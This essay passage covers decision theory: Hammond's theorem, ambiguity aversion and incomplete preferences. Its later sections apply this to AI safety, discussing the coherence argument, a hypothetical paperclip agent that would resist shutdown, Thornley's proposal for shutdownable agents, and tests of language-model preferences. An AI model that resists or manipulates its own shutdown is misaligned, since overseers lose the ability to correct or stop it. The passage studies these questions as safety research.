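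No state can have probability zero. If one did, she could prefer p to q in that state and yet be indifferent between prospects that differ only there, which would violate the "if and only if" above. This matches the pruning of zero-probability branches at chance nodes.

In 1988 Hammond began with a behaviour norm and imposed conditions on it, but in the 2022 paper he begins with preferences between pairs of prospects, with one set of preferences for each event the person might learn. He calls these preferences "prerational" if some rule of behaviour, covering every finite tree, would always avoid predictably regrettable consequences. By this he means the results of mistakes that the person could have recognized beforehand, not bad luck or feelings of disappointment. His model is Savage's car buyer, who would not pay $93.85 for a radio if he already had the car.

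Hammond was responding to Gilboa, who had proposed calling behaviour irrational only if the person would want to change it after seeing it analysed. By that standard, someone could study the sure-thing principle, violate it and feel no regret. Hammond instead considers regret about consequences rather than about violating axioms, and he proves much the same theorem as before, that preferences are prerational exactly when they form an ordering given each event and satisfy both independence and the sure-thing principle.

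The main change is that subtree consistency is no longer a separate premise. Hammond defines a person's actual behaviour at a node as her move at the start of the subtree there, whatever she planned earlier. Dynamic consistency is then "satisfied by construction" (Hammond 2025, *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*). A resolute chooser, who keeps to a plan she would not choose if she considered the subtree alone, used to violate a premise, but under the new definition her conduct does not count as a behaviour rule. This makes the theory tidier, but McClennen could object to the definition for the same reasons he objected to the premise.

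### The charge of absurdity

Other critics of ambiguity aversion argue from what it leads people to do in particular decision trees. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, contend that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behavior that most economists would call absurd. They work out the cases in an earlier draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), where they adopt a test much like Gilboa's, under which a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after someone explains what it involves.

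A naive chooser does not foresee that she will change her mind. She can have the ticket on "red or yellow" free, or pay $1 to enter the $100 tree. She pays because she plans to take black, which makes the tree worth $65.67 to her after the fee. But if the ball is not yellow, she takes red instead, so she has paid $1 for the same bet on "red or yellow" that she could have had free.

Another person always keeps to her plans. She starts in the $0 tree and can pay a fee to turn it into the $100 tree. If the fee is $30, she pays it and plans to take black, because $66.67 less the fee is more than the $33.33 she expects from red in the $0 tree. If the fee is $40, she keeps her money and plans to take red. Once she knows that the ball is not yellow, she can't recover any fee she paid, and both tickets offer the same prize whether or not she paid. Yet her choice of ticket still depends on whether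 she paid. Al-Najjar and Weinstein call this sensitivity to sunk cost, an error that economics teachers try to teach their students to avoid.

One explanation of the choices Ellsberg described is that people apply a sensible habit where it isn't needed. Outside the laboratory, people who offer bets often know more than those who accept them, or can influence the odds, so it is wise to avoid bets with unknown chances. Subjects may carry this caution into experiments where nobody can manipulate the urn.

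In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi replies that Al-Najjar and Weinstein's cases reveal a trade-off that specialists already knew. A theory can have any two of full freedom to represent attitudes to ambiguity, plan consistency, and separability. Al-Najjar and Weinstein refuse to give up either of the last two, which Siniscalchi regards as their own taste in models. He adds that someone who has thought over her preferences and feels no embarrassment passes their own test. He also doubts that a misplaced habit could explain results that experimenters have found in many countries and age groups.

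Siniscalchi agrees that the naive chooser is irrational, since she ends up with less than she could have had whichever ball comes up. He finds the sunk-cost case less convincing. Comparing the two trees with a fee of zero would show the same difference in behaviour, so the fee matters only because it determines which tree she enters. This seems right, but it is still odd that her choice between red and black depends on what yellow would have paid, even after she knows that the ball is not yellow. Siniscalchi shows that the test of embarrassment cannot refute ambiguity aversion for everyone, but a person still has to decide which of the three things to give up, and each choice has a drawback.

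### Foresight and unwanted information

A sophisticated chooser accepts that her later preferences may conflict with her current plan, so she predicts her later choices and plans around them. Suppose she can choose between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow" now, or first hear whether the ball is yellow. If she chooses now, she takes "black or yellow", worth $66.67. She knows that if she listens, she will switch to red on hearing "not yellow", so listening is worth only $33.33. She therefore refuses the free information and would pay almost $33.33 to avoid it.

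Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this untenable in someone who complains of having too little information. They contrast her with a smoker who throws away his cigarettes. The smoker cannot reason away his craving, but she could change how she thinks about the urn.

Siniscalchi denies that the chooser dislikes information, because listening changes both what she knows and which preferences will govern her choice. If she could bind herself to a plan, information could never hurt, since she could plan to ignore it. He supports this with a modified tree. In the colours used here, a chooser who does not listen must pick between "red or yellow" and black alone, while one who listens can pick separately after each answer. With a binding plan, listening would let her combine black with yellow and raise her lowest expected payoff from $33.33 to $66.67. Without one, she foresees taking red, so her lowest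 expected payoff is $33.33 whether or not she listens, and her inability to commit cancels the information's value.

Siniscalchi thereby explains her refusal, but refusing can still cost her money. If she pays $10 not to hear, she holds the bet on "black or yellow" minus $10. If she had listened and taken black anyway, she would have been $10 better off whatever color was drawn. The sophisticated Allais chooser who pays $1,000 to restrict her later choice is in the same position.

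### Beliefs that follow the plan

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed in 2007 that the chooser keep her plan and adjust her updating to fit it. In the $100 tree, she plans to take black. When she learns that the ball is not yellow, she discards every probability function that gave black less than 1/6 (fewer than 15 black balls) and updates the rest. Her probabilities for black and red now each range from 1/3 to 2/3. Both tickets are therefore worth $33.33, so she is willing to take black as planned. Discarding slightly more functions would make her strictly prefer black. In the $0 tree, where she plans to take red, she discards no functions.

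This procedure gives up separability. It does for beliefs what Machina's rule did for preferences, and it protects her from both the naive chooser's loss and the sophisticated chooser's fee. But the same news now leads to different beliefs about the same urn, depending on a prize she can no longer win. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also find the procedure circular, because she updates in order to decide what to do, yet must know what she will do before she can update.

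Siniscalchi shares their misgivings about giving up separability but uses a different example. Suppose she knows that at most 30 of the balls are black. In the $100 tree, taking black and taking red are now equally good plans. If she plans to take black, she can keep only the probability function that makes all three colours equally likely. After learning "not yellow", she therefore has a single probability of 1/2 for each remaining colour, and no ambiguity is left. In the $0 tree she keeps her whole set, and her probability for black ranges from 0 to 1/2. She knows exactly the same things in both trees, and ambiguity is supposed to reflect how much a person knows, so this difference is a serious difficulty for anyone who defends Ellsberg's choices as a reasonable response to missing information.

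### Rectangular sets

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead restrict the sets of probability functions, requiring each set to be "rectangular" relative to the information the person will receive. If one function in the set assigns some probability to "not yellow", and another assigns some probability to red given "not yellow", the set must also contain a function that assigns both probabilities. She can then calculate a plan's lowest expected payoff from the lowest expected payoffs of its parts, so she has no reason to abandon the plan halfway.

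The Ellsberg set does not meet this condition. Its probabilities for "not yellow" range from 1/3 to 1, and its probabilities for red given "not yellow" also range from 1/3 to 1. A rectangular set must include every combination, so the probability of red, which is the product of the two, ranges from 1/9 to 1. The smallest rectangular set that contains the original one changes her valuations as follows:

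| Ticket | Lowest expected payoff, original set | Lowest expected payoff, rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $33.33 | $11.11 |
| Black | $0 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| Black or yellow | $66.67 | $0 |

She still prefers red to black, but now she also prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", so the Ellsberg pattern has disappeared. She no longer changes her mind after the draw, but only because she treats the chance of red as almost entirely unknown, even though she knows that exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red.

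The original set is rectangular for some other kinds of news. If she will learn only whether the ball is red, or will learn its exact colour, she can keep both her Ellsberg choices and her plans. Siniscalchi reports that this approach has been the most popular in applications, and it suits an economist who models an investor receiving news in a known order. It is a weaker answer to Hammond, because his premises cover every finite tree, including the one where she learns that the ball is not yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein likewise object that a theory of rational choice should not ignore information that creates problems for it.

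### Imprecise rules and backward induction

Someone who maximizes her lowest expected payoff has an ordering but violates the sure-thing principle. Levi's E-admissibility gives up the ordering instead, as does maximality, a related rule that rejects an option only if some single alternative has higher expected utility under every probability function in the set. In the earlier example, a woman can have a €10 ticket on rain, a €10 ticket on dry weather, or €4 for certain. E-admissibility requires her to refuse the €4 in a direct choice among all three. Maximality permits her to take it, because each ticket is worth only €3 at one end of her range of probabilities.

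Huntley and Troffaes show that both rules fail subtree consistency, which requires an ordering. Suppose the woman can take a slightly improved rain ticket, paying €10.01, or move on to a choice between the ordinary rain ticket and the dry-weather ticket. Over the whole tree, both rules reject the ordinary rain ticket because the improved one is better at every permitted probability. But both rules accept the ordinary rain ticket when the later node is considered on its own.

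Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions*, prove that such a person can solve a tree by working backward, provided that every state has positive probability under every function. At each node she discards the partial plans that her rule rejects there and carries the rest back to the previous node. At the root she is left with exactly the plans she would have accepted by comparing all the complete plans at once. In the rain example she keeps both tickets at the later node, then drops the ordinary rain ticket at the root when she compares it with the improved one.

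In their worked example, a walker must decide whether to take a waterproof, and can first buy a newspaper with a weather forecast. With exact probabilities, she should buy the newspaper if it costs less than 1.2 units of utility. They then suppose that she trusts these probabilities only 90%, and allows the remaining 10% to follow any distribution. She has six plans, and working backward with maximality eliminates every plan in which she buys the newspaper and ignores its advice, leaving three. She should buy it if it costs less than 0.58 and not if it costs more than 1.58, and in between she may do either.

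The method works because, under both rules, a move that she rejects in a subtree cannot belong to an acceptable plan for the whole tree. This is not true for the person who maximizes her lowest expected payoff. At the decision node in the $100 tree, she rejects black because its worst case is an urn without black balls. But in that case the other 60 balls are all yellow, and yellow pays $100, so the missing black balls do not hurt the plan as a whole. Working backward therefore leads her to a plan worth $33.33 when one worth $66.67 was available.

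E-admissibility and maximality avoid this trouble partly by being less restrictive. In Ellsberg's problem both permit either ticket in each pair, before and after the news about yellow. They therefore allow the choices Ellsberg described but do not explain why anyone would strictly prefer them. Solving a tree backward also does not ensure that the person will follow the solution. If the woman moves on and then considers the later node afresh, she may take the ordinary rain ticket. Huntley and Troffaes acknowledge that only her own resolution holds her to the plan, which is the problem McClennen faced. They mention an alternative from Seidenfeld, in which she works backward and treats her later choice among acceptable options as an event she knows nothing about. This restores subtree consistency, but she may still end up with the worse ticket.

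### Which condition people violate

Experimenters have tested whether ambiguity-averse people give up plan consistency or separability, which these researchers call "dynamic consistency" and "consequentialism". In *A dynamic Ellsberg urn experiment*, Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort (2012) extended the three-colour problem to compare choices made with and without partial information about the ball. More subjects respected separability than plan consistency, and the difference was larger among ambiguity-averse subjects. Subjects who violated either condition were less confident in their answers, which suggests that some violations were mistakes or close calls.

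Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2021), in *Testing dynamic consistency and consequentialism under ambiguity*, used another variant of the urn and asked each subject to choose both before and after receiving a signal. In their sample, 42% were ambiguity neutral, and about two thirds of these satisfied both separability and plan consistency, as expected utility with Bayesian updating predicts. About a third were ambiguity averse. Most of them satisfied separability but violated plan consistency, and violations of plan consistency were about twice as common as violations of separability. Bleichrodt and colleagues take this as support for dropping plan consistency from models of ambiguity aversion.

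On this evidence, most ambiguity-averse people do not update as Hanany and Klibanoff propose. They treat the later choice as a separate problem, much as Hammond says they should. The premise of his argument that they violate is therefore consequentialism, because what they end up with depends on whether they choose before or after the news. The experiments do not settle whether this is rational, but they suggest that someone who wants to keep both her Ellsberg choices and her plans will have to resist a change of mind that most ambiguity-averse people undergo.

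## The debate over coherent AI agents

Most ambiguity-averse people in these experiments do not act as expected utility theory requires, but some AI safety researchers expect that capable AI agents will. Their reasoning, known as the coherence argument, is that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, which leaves it with something it considers worse than what it could have had. A sufficiently capable agent would avoid these strategies, so it would act as if it maximized expected utility. This matters for safety because such an agent may have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, whatever its goal.

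### From vulnerabilities to theorems

Steve Omohundro gave an early version in a 2007 paper on self-improving AI. He presented expected utility theory as "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings helped found the field of AI safety, later described a large family of "coherence theorems" that all lead to expected utility.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that none of the cited theorems shows that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage derive a utility function from axioms about preference and do not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem connects dominated strategies with expected utility,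 but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

A commenter objected that a short description of a theorem need not list every assumption. He also proved a small theorem showing that an agent with cyclic preferences can lose money. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that preferences without cycles may still be incomplete. In the end, they agreed about the mathematics but not about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

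Hammond's theorem, which is not on Thornley's list, does derive completeness, but not by a money pump. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends each axiom of expected utility theory by describing trades that would leave a violator worse off. Hammond's proof involves no exploiter or payments. It shows that a violator must break subtree consistency or Hammond's consequentialism somewhere among all finite trees, but leaves open whether doing so would leave the violator worse off. Anyone who uses the theorem to predict how AI agents will behave therefore needs a reason to expect them to satisfy those premises, and expecting them to avoid losses is not enough.

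### An agent with a gap in its preferences

Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg does not change this. If the agent were indifferent, it would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. Thornley says that such an agent has a "preferential gap", which makes its preferences incomplete. The agent prefers the egg with the dollar (A) to the egg alone (A-minus) but has no preference between either of them and the album (B).

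The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a tree like this one in 1997:

```
             ┌── A
[choice] ────┤               ┌── B
             └── [choice] ───┤
                             └── A-minus
```

The agent may move on, because it considers B no worse than A. At the later node it may take A-minus, because it considers A-minus no worse than B. It then has the egg without the dollar, although it could have had both.

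Hammond's premises cannot all hold for this agent, which is in the same position as the woman who could take an improved rain ticket. In a direct choice among the three options, it would naturally accept A or B and refuse A-minus, so Hammond's consequentialism rules out A-minus in the tree. But subtree consistency requires the agent to accept A-minus at the later node, as it would if the tree began there.

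The agent cannot escape Hammond's argument by changing its answer in the direct choice. If it accepted A-minus, Hammond could use a tree that puts A and A-minus together at a later node, where the agent takes only A. If it accepted only A or only B, he could use a tree that puts A and B together at a later node. The agent accepts both there, so it would have to accept both in the direct choice as well.

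### Remembering what it passed up

Thornley proposes avoiding the loss with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. After passing up A, an agent with this policy refuses A-minus and takes B. The policy violates subtree consistency, because the agent would accept A-minus if it faced the later choice alone. It satisfies Hammond's consequentialism in this tree, since the agent ends up with A or B, just as in the direct choice.

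This resembles resolute choice, except that McClennen's resolute chooser may later have to act against her preferences at the time, whereas this agent has no preference between B and A-minus and so gives up nothing by taking B. Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its later options and choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A, and the policy forbids B because B is worse than A. The policy would conflict with the agent's preferences if the only other option, C, were worse than B. But then both later options would be worse than A, and the agent would have foreseen this and taken A.

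Sami Petersen develops a similar rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), using a modified version of Hammond's trees. At each node, the agent considers the plans its preferences allow and discards any that was worse than another such plan at an earlier point. Petersen proves that in trees without uncertainty, this agent can reach exactly the outcomes it would accept in a direct choice. With uncertainty, it still avoids dominated plans if it works backward through the tree. If it instead looks ahead afresh at each node, his proof also assumes that an event's probability doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterward.

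Hammond's worry about history applies here too, because two agents with the same preferences and options may choose differently if only one of them has turned down A. But the agent has less to remember than under Machina's rule. It needs a list of the options it has turned down, which software can keep, rather than the probability and payoff of every risk it has run.

Another worry is that the agent will accumulate so many past refusals that it ends up behaving as if its preferences were complete. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, an observer can predict where it will stop, but it could equally well have gone to the water. He proves that, for agents that do not know the structure of their tree in advance, this completion does not occur if no new options appear and is permanently limited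 if they do. A commenter on *Invulnerable incomplete preferences* replied that the rule merely moves all the completion to the start, when the agent picks its plan. That seems right about what the agent does after picking a plan, but not about which plans it may pick, which is what researchers who want incomplete preferences care about.

### Why anyone would want incomplete preferences

Thornley wants to give agents incomplete preferences so that they accept shutdown. In *The shutdown problem*, he considers an agent that makes money for its owners. To be useful, it must prefer a long run in which it earns $2 to one in which it earns $1. A third possible run is short and ends in early shutdown. If the agent's preferences are complete, it can lack a preference between two runs only by being indifferent. If it is indifferent between the short run and the $1 long run, it prefers the $2 long run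 to the short run. If it is indifferent between the short run and the $2 long run, it prefers the short run to the $1 long run. Either way, it sometimes has a preference about when it shuts down, so it may have a reason to prevent or cause its shutdown.

An agent with preferential gaps avoids this. Here A and A-minus are the two long runs, and B is the short run. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. An agent will rarely know how long it will run, so Thornley (2025) extends the idea to lotteries in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. He assumes that an agent which lacks a preference between several outcomes will not give up anything to make one of them more likely, just as someone with no favourite flavour would not bribe an ice cream seller to rig a prize wheel.

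Suppose an agent that makes paperclips can allow or resist shutdown:

| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip, probability 0.9 | 3 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips, probability 0.1 | 2 paperclips, probability 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the two actions separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip at each length, so it allows shutdown.

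This restraint may make the agent less useful. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button made the game longer. The trained agents varied the length of the game almost at random, as intended, and collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length. But they would keep choosing the short game half the time even if the long one offered far more coins, so Thorstad concludes that the lost performance can grow without limit. The agent is no worse off by its own preferences, since it does not prefer the longer game, but the people who wanted the coins get fewer of them.

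### Complete preferences or complete behaviour

On August 9, 2026, Vasco Grilo posted *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, a plain-language summary of Hammond's theorem, on the Effective Altruism Forum. The AI model Claude Opus 5 wrote the summary, and Hammond approved of it. Anthony DiGiovanni objected that the theorem shows only that a complete ranking can describe an agent's behaviour. He was asking whether an agent should have complete preferences while it is still comparing its options. An agent could behave as if it had precise probabilities and utilities without using any to decide.

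Grilo agreed, although he said he had only skimmed Hammond's article. He added that completeness comes almost entirely from the requirement that a behaviour norm always allow at least one move, and that the theorem cannot distinguish equally good options from incomparable ones.

That is true of any single pair, but it understates what the theorem excludes. The agent with the egg and the album picks arbitrarily between incomparable options, and no complete and transitive ranking describes its choices. Such a ranking would make B as good as both A and A-minus, although the agent prefers A to A-minus. Hammond's premises therefore rule out some ways of choosing between incomparable options, but they allow an agent to find the egg and the album incomparable if it settles every such case by a fixed rule that amounts to a complete ranking. DiGiovanni is right that the theorem does not constrain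 how this agent thinks.

### Giving up independence

Some critics of the coherence argument keep completeness and give up independence instead. The LessWrong post *On The Independence Axiom* calls Hammond's theorem the best case for independence, and restates its premises as plan consistency and separability. It argues that these premises are sufficient but not necessary for avoiding exploitation, because an agent that keeps to its plans cannot be led into a losing trade partway through. The post applies this idea, which McClennen called resolute choice, to ergodicity economics, which evaluates gambles by how fast wealth grows over time, and to "updateless" agents, which choose a policy at the start and keep to it whatever they learn later.

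Thornley replied that the post ignores Gustafsson's dilemma for resolute choice. When it is time to carry out the plan, the agent either acts against its preferences, which seems irrational, or has changed them, in which case its success does not vindicate the preferences it started with. The author answered that an agent concerned with its whole trajectory has the same preference at every node, so neither happens. This answer works if the agent's preferences are about whole trajectories, but then Hammond can ask whether the earlier part of a trajectory belongs in its consequences.

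Thornley also corrected the post's claim that sophisticated choosers are safe from money pumps. Such choosers may pay for something they could have kept for free, as the author conceded in a note. Another commenter doubted that ergodicity economics violates independence at all, because maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth leads to much the same choices. The author replied that the two differ when gains add to wealth instead of multiplying it. This dispute concerns the example, and the post's logical point holds without it.

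### What training would reward

Hammond's proofs can use any finite tree, but a real system faces only some of these trees. Thornley collects statements of the coherence argument, one of which includes the caveat that the situations in which an agent would lose "may not arise". The philosopher Adam Bales argues in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* that the step from avoiding exploitation to maximizing expected utility fails. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that maximizing expected utility exactly is computationally intractable, and that many deployed systems only approximate it.

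Training mostly penalizes bad results, not violations of Hammond's premises. Thornley gives the example of an agent that fetches coffee. Training will not discourage it from picking at random between two identical cups, because its user has no reason to complain. But training will discourage it from bribing the barista to hand over the cup on the right, because that wastes the user's money. By the same reasoning, training against losses does not penalize an agent that remembers the options it passed up, because such an agent avoids the losses that the money pump relies on.

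An agent that sees only its present options automatically satisfies subtree consistency, because it cannot tell whether it has already turned down A. If it has preferential gaps, it will sometimes end up with A-minus instead of A, so training may push it toward complete preferences. A language model that can read the record of its earlier choices can avoid this loss without complete preferences.

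Behaviour learned in some trees may also carry over to others. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed in 2023 that training does not constrain what an agent wants in new situations. Thorstad finds this implausible, because a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino garden snake. An agent could therefore satisfy Hammond's premises in trees it never saw in training. But it could just as well carry over a habit of basing choices on its history, so generalization alone does not favour expected utility.

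### Tests on language models

Researchers have begun to measure how coherent language models' preferences are. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for random error. Larger models expressed their preferences more confidently and had fewer cycles, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better. The paper used confidence as one proxy for completeness, but confidence doesn't distinguish a preferential gap from indifference. Telling them apart would require improving one option slightly and checking whether the model then reliably chose it.

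*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the procedure with seven models and outcomes of four kinds, about religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, and at least 88.9% for every model and kind of outcome. The study found that these preferences did not reliably act as incentives in the models' behaviour.

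A model's choices can be predicted this accurately and still be systematically inconsistent. Suppose a model chooses x over y 90% of the time, y over z 90% of the time, and x over z only 60% of the time. A single ranking predicts its usual choice in every pair. But if each option had a fixed utility and choices varied only through independent random error, the model would have to choose x over z at least 90% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests this stricter condition and rejects the single-utility explanation in nearly all cases. The models may be switching between several rankings, which would make them more like Levi's choosers, who have many probability functions, than like Hammond's.

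*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asks models which of two moral violations is worse, using seven moral principles. The weaker of its two specifications requires a model to follow some fixed ranking at least half the time in each pair. The imaginary model above would meet this specification but not the stricter one, so a claim that a model's preferences are transitive means little unless we know which specification it met.

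Other tests start from the axioms of expected utility theory. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) evaluates models on four of them, including completeness, transitivity and independence. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) defines its "completeness index" as the probability that a model's answer is one of the options on offer. The index corresponds to Hammond's requirement that a behaviour norm always allow some move, so a model could score perfectly and still have preferential gaps.

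These designs are relevant to Hammond's conclusions, but none tests subtree consistency. To test it, researchers could offer a model a choice between B and A-minus in a fresh conversation, then offer the same choice after the model has turned down A. They would need to repeat this many times, because models answer partly at random. In both cases, they would also have to tell the model that only the remaining options can affect the result. If the model chose A-minus much less often after turning down A, it would be using its history as Thornley and Petersen propose.
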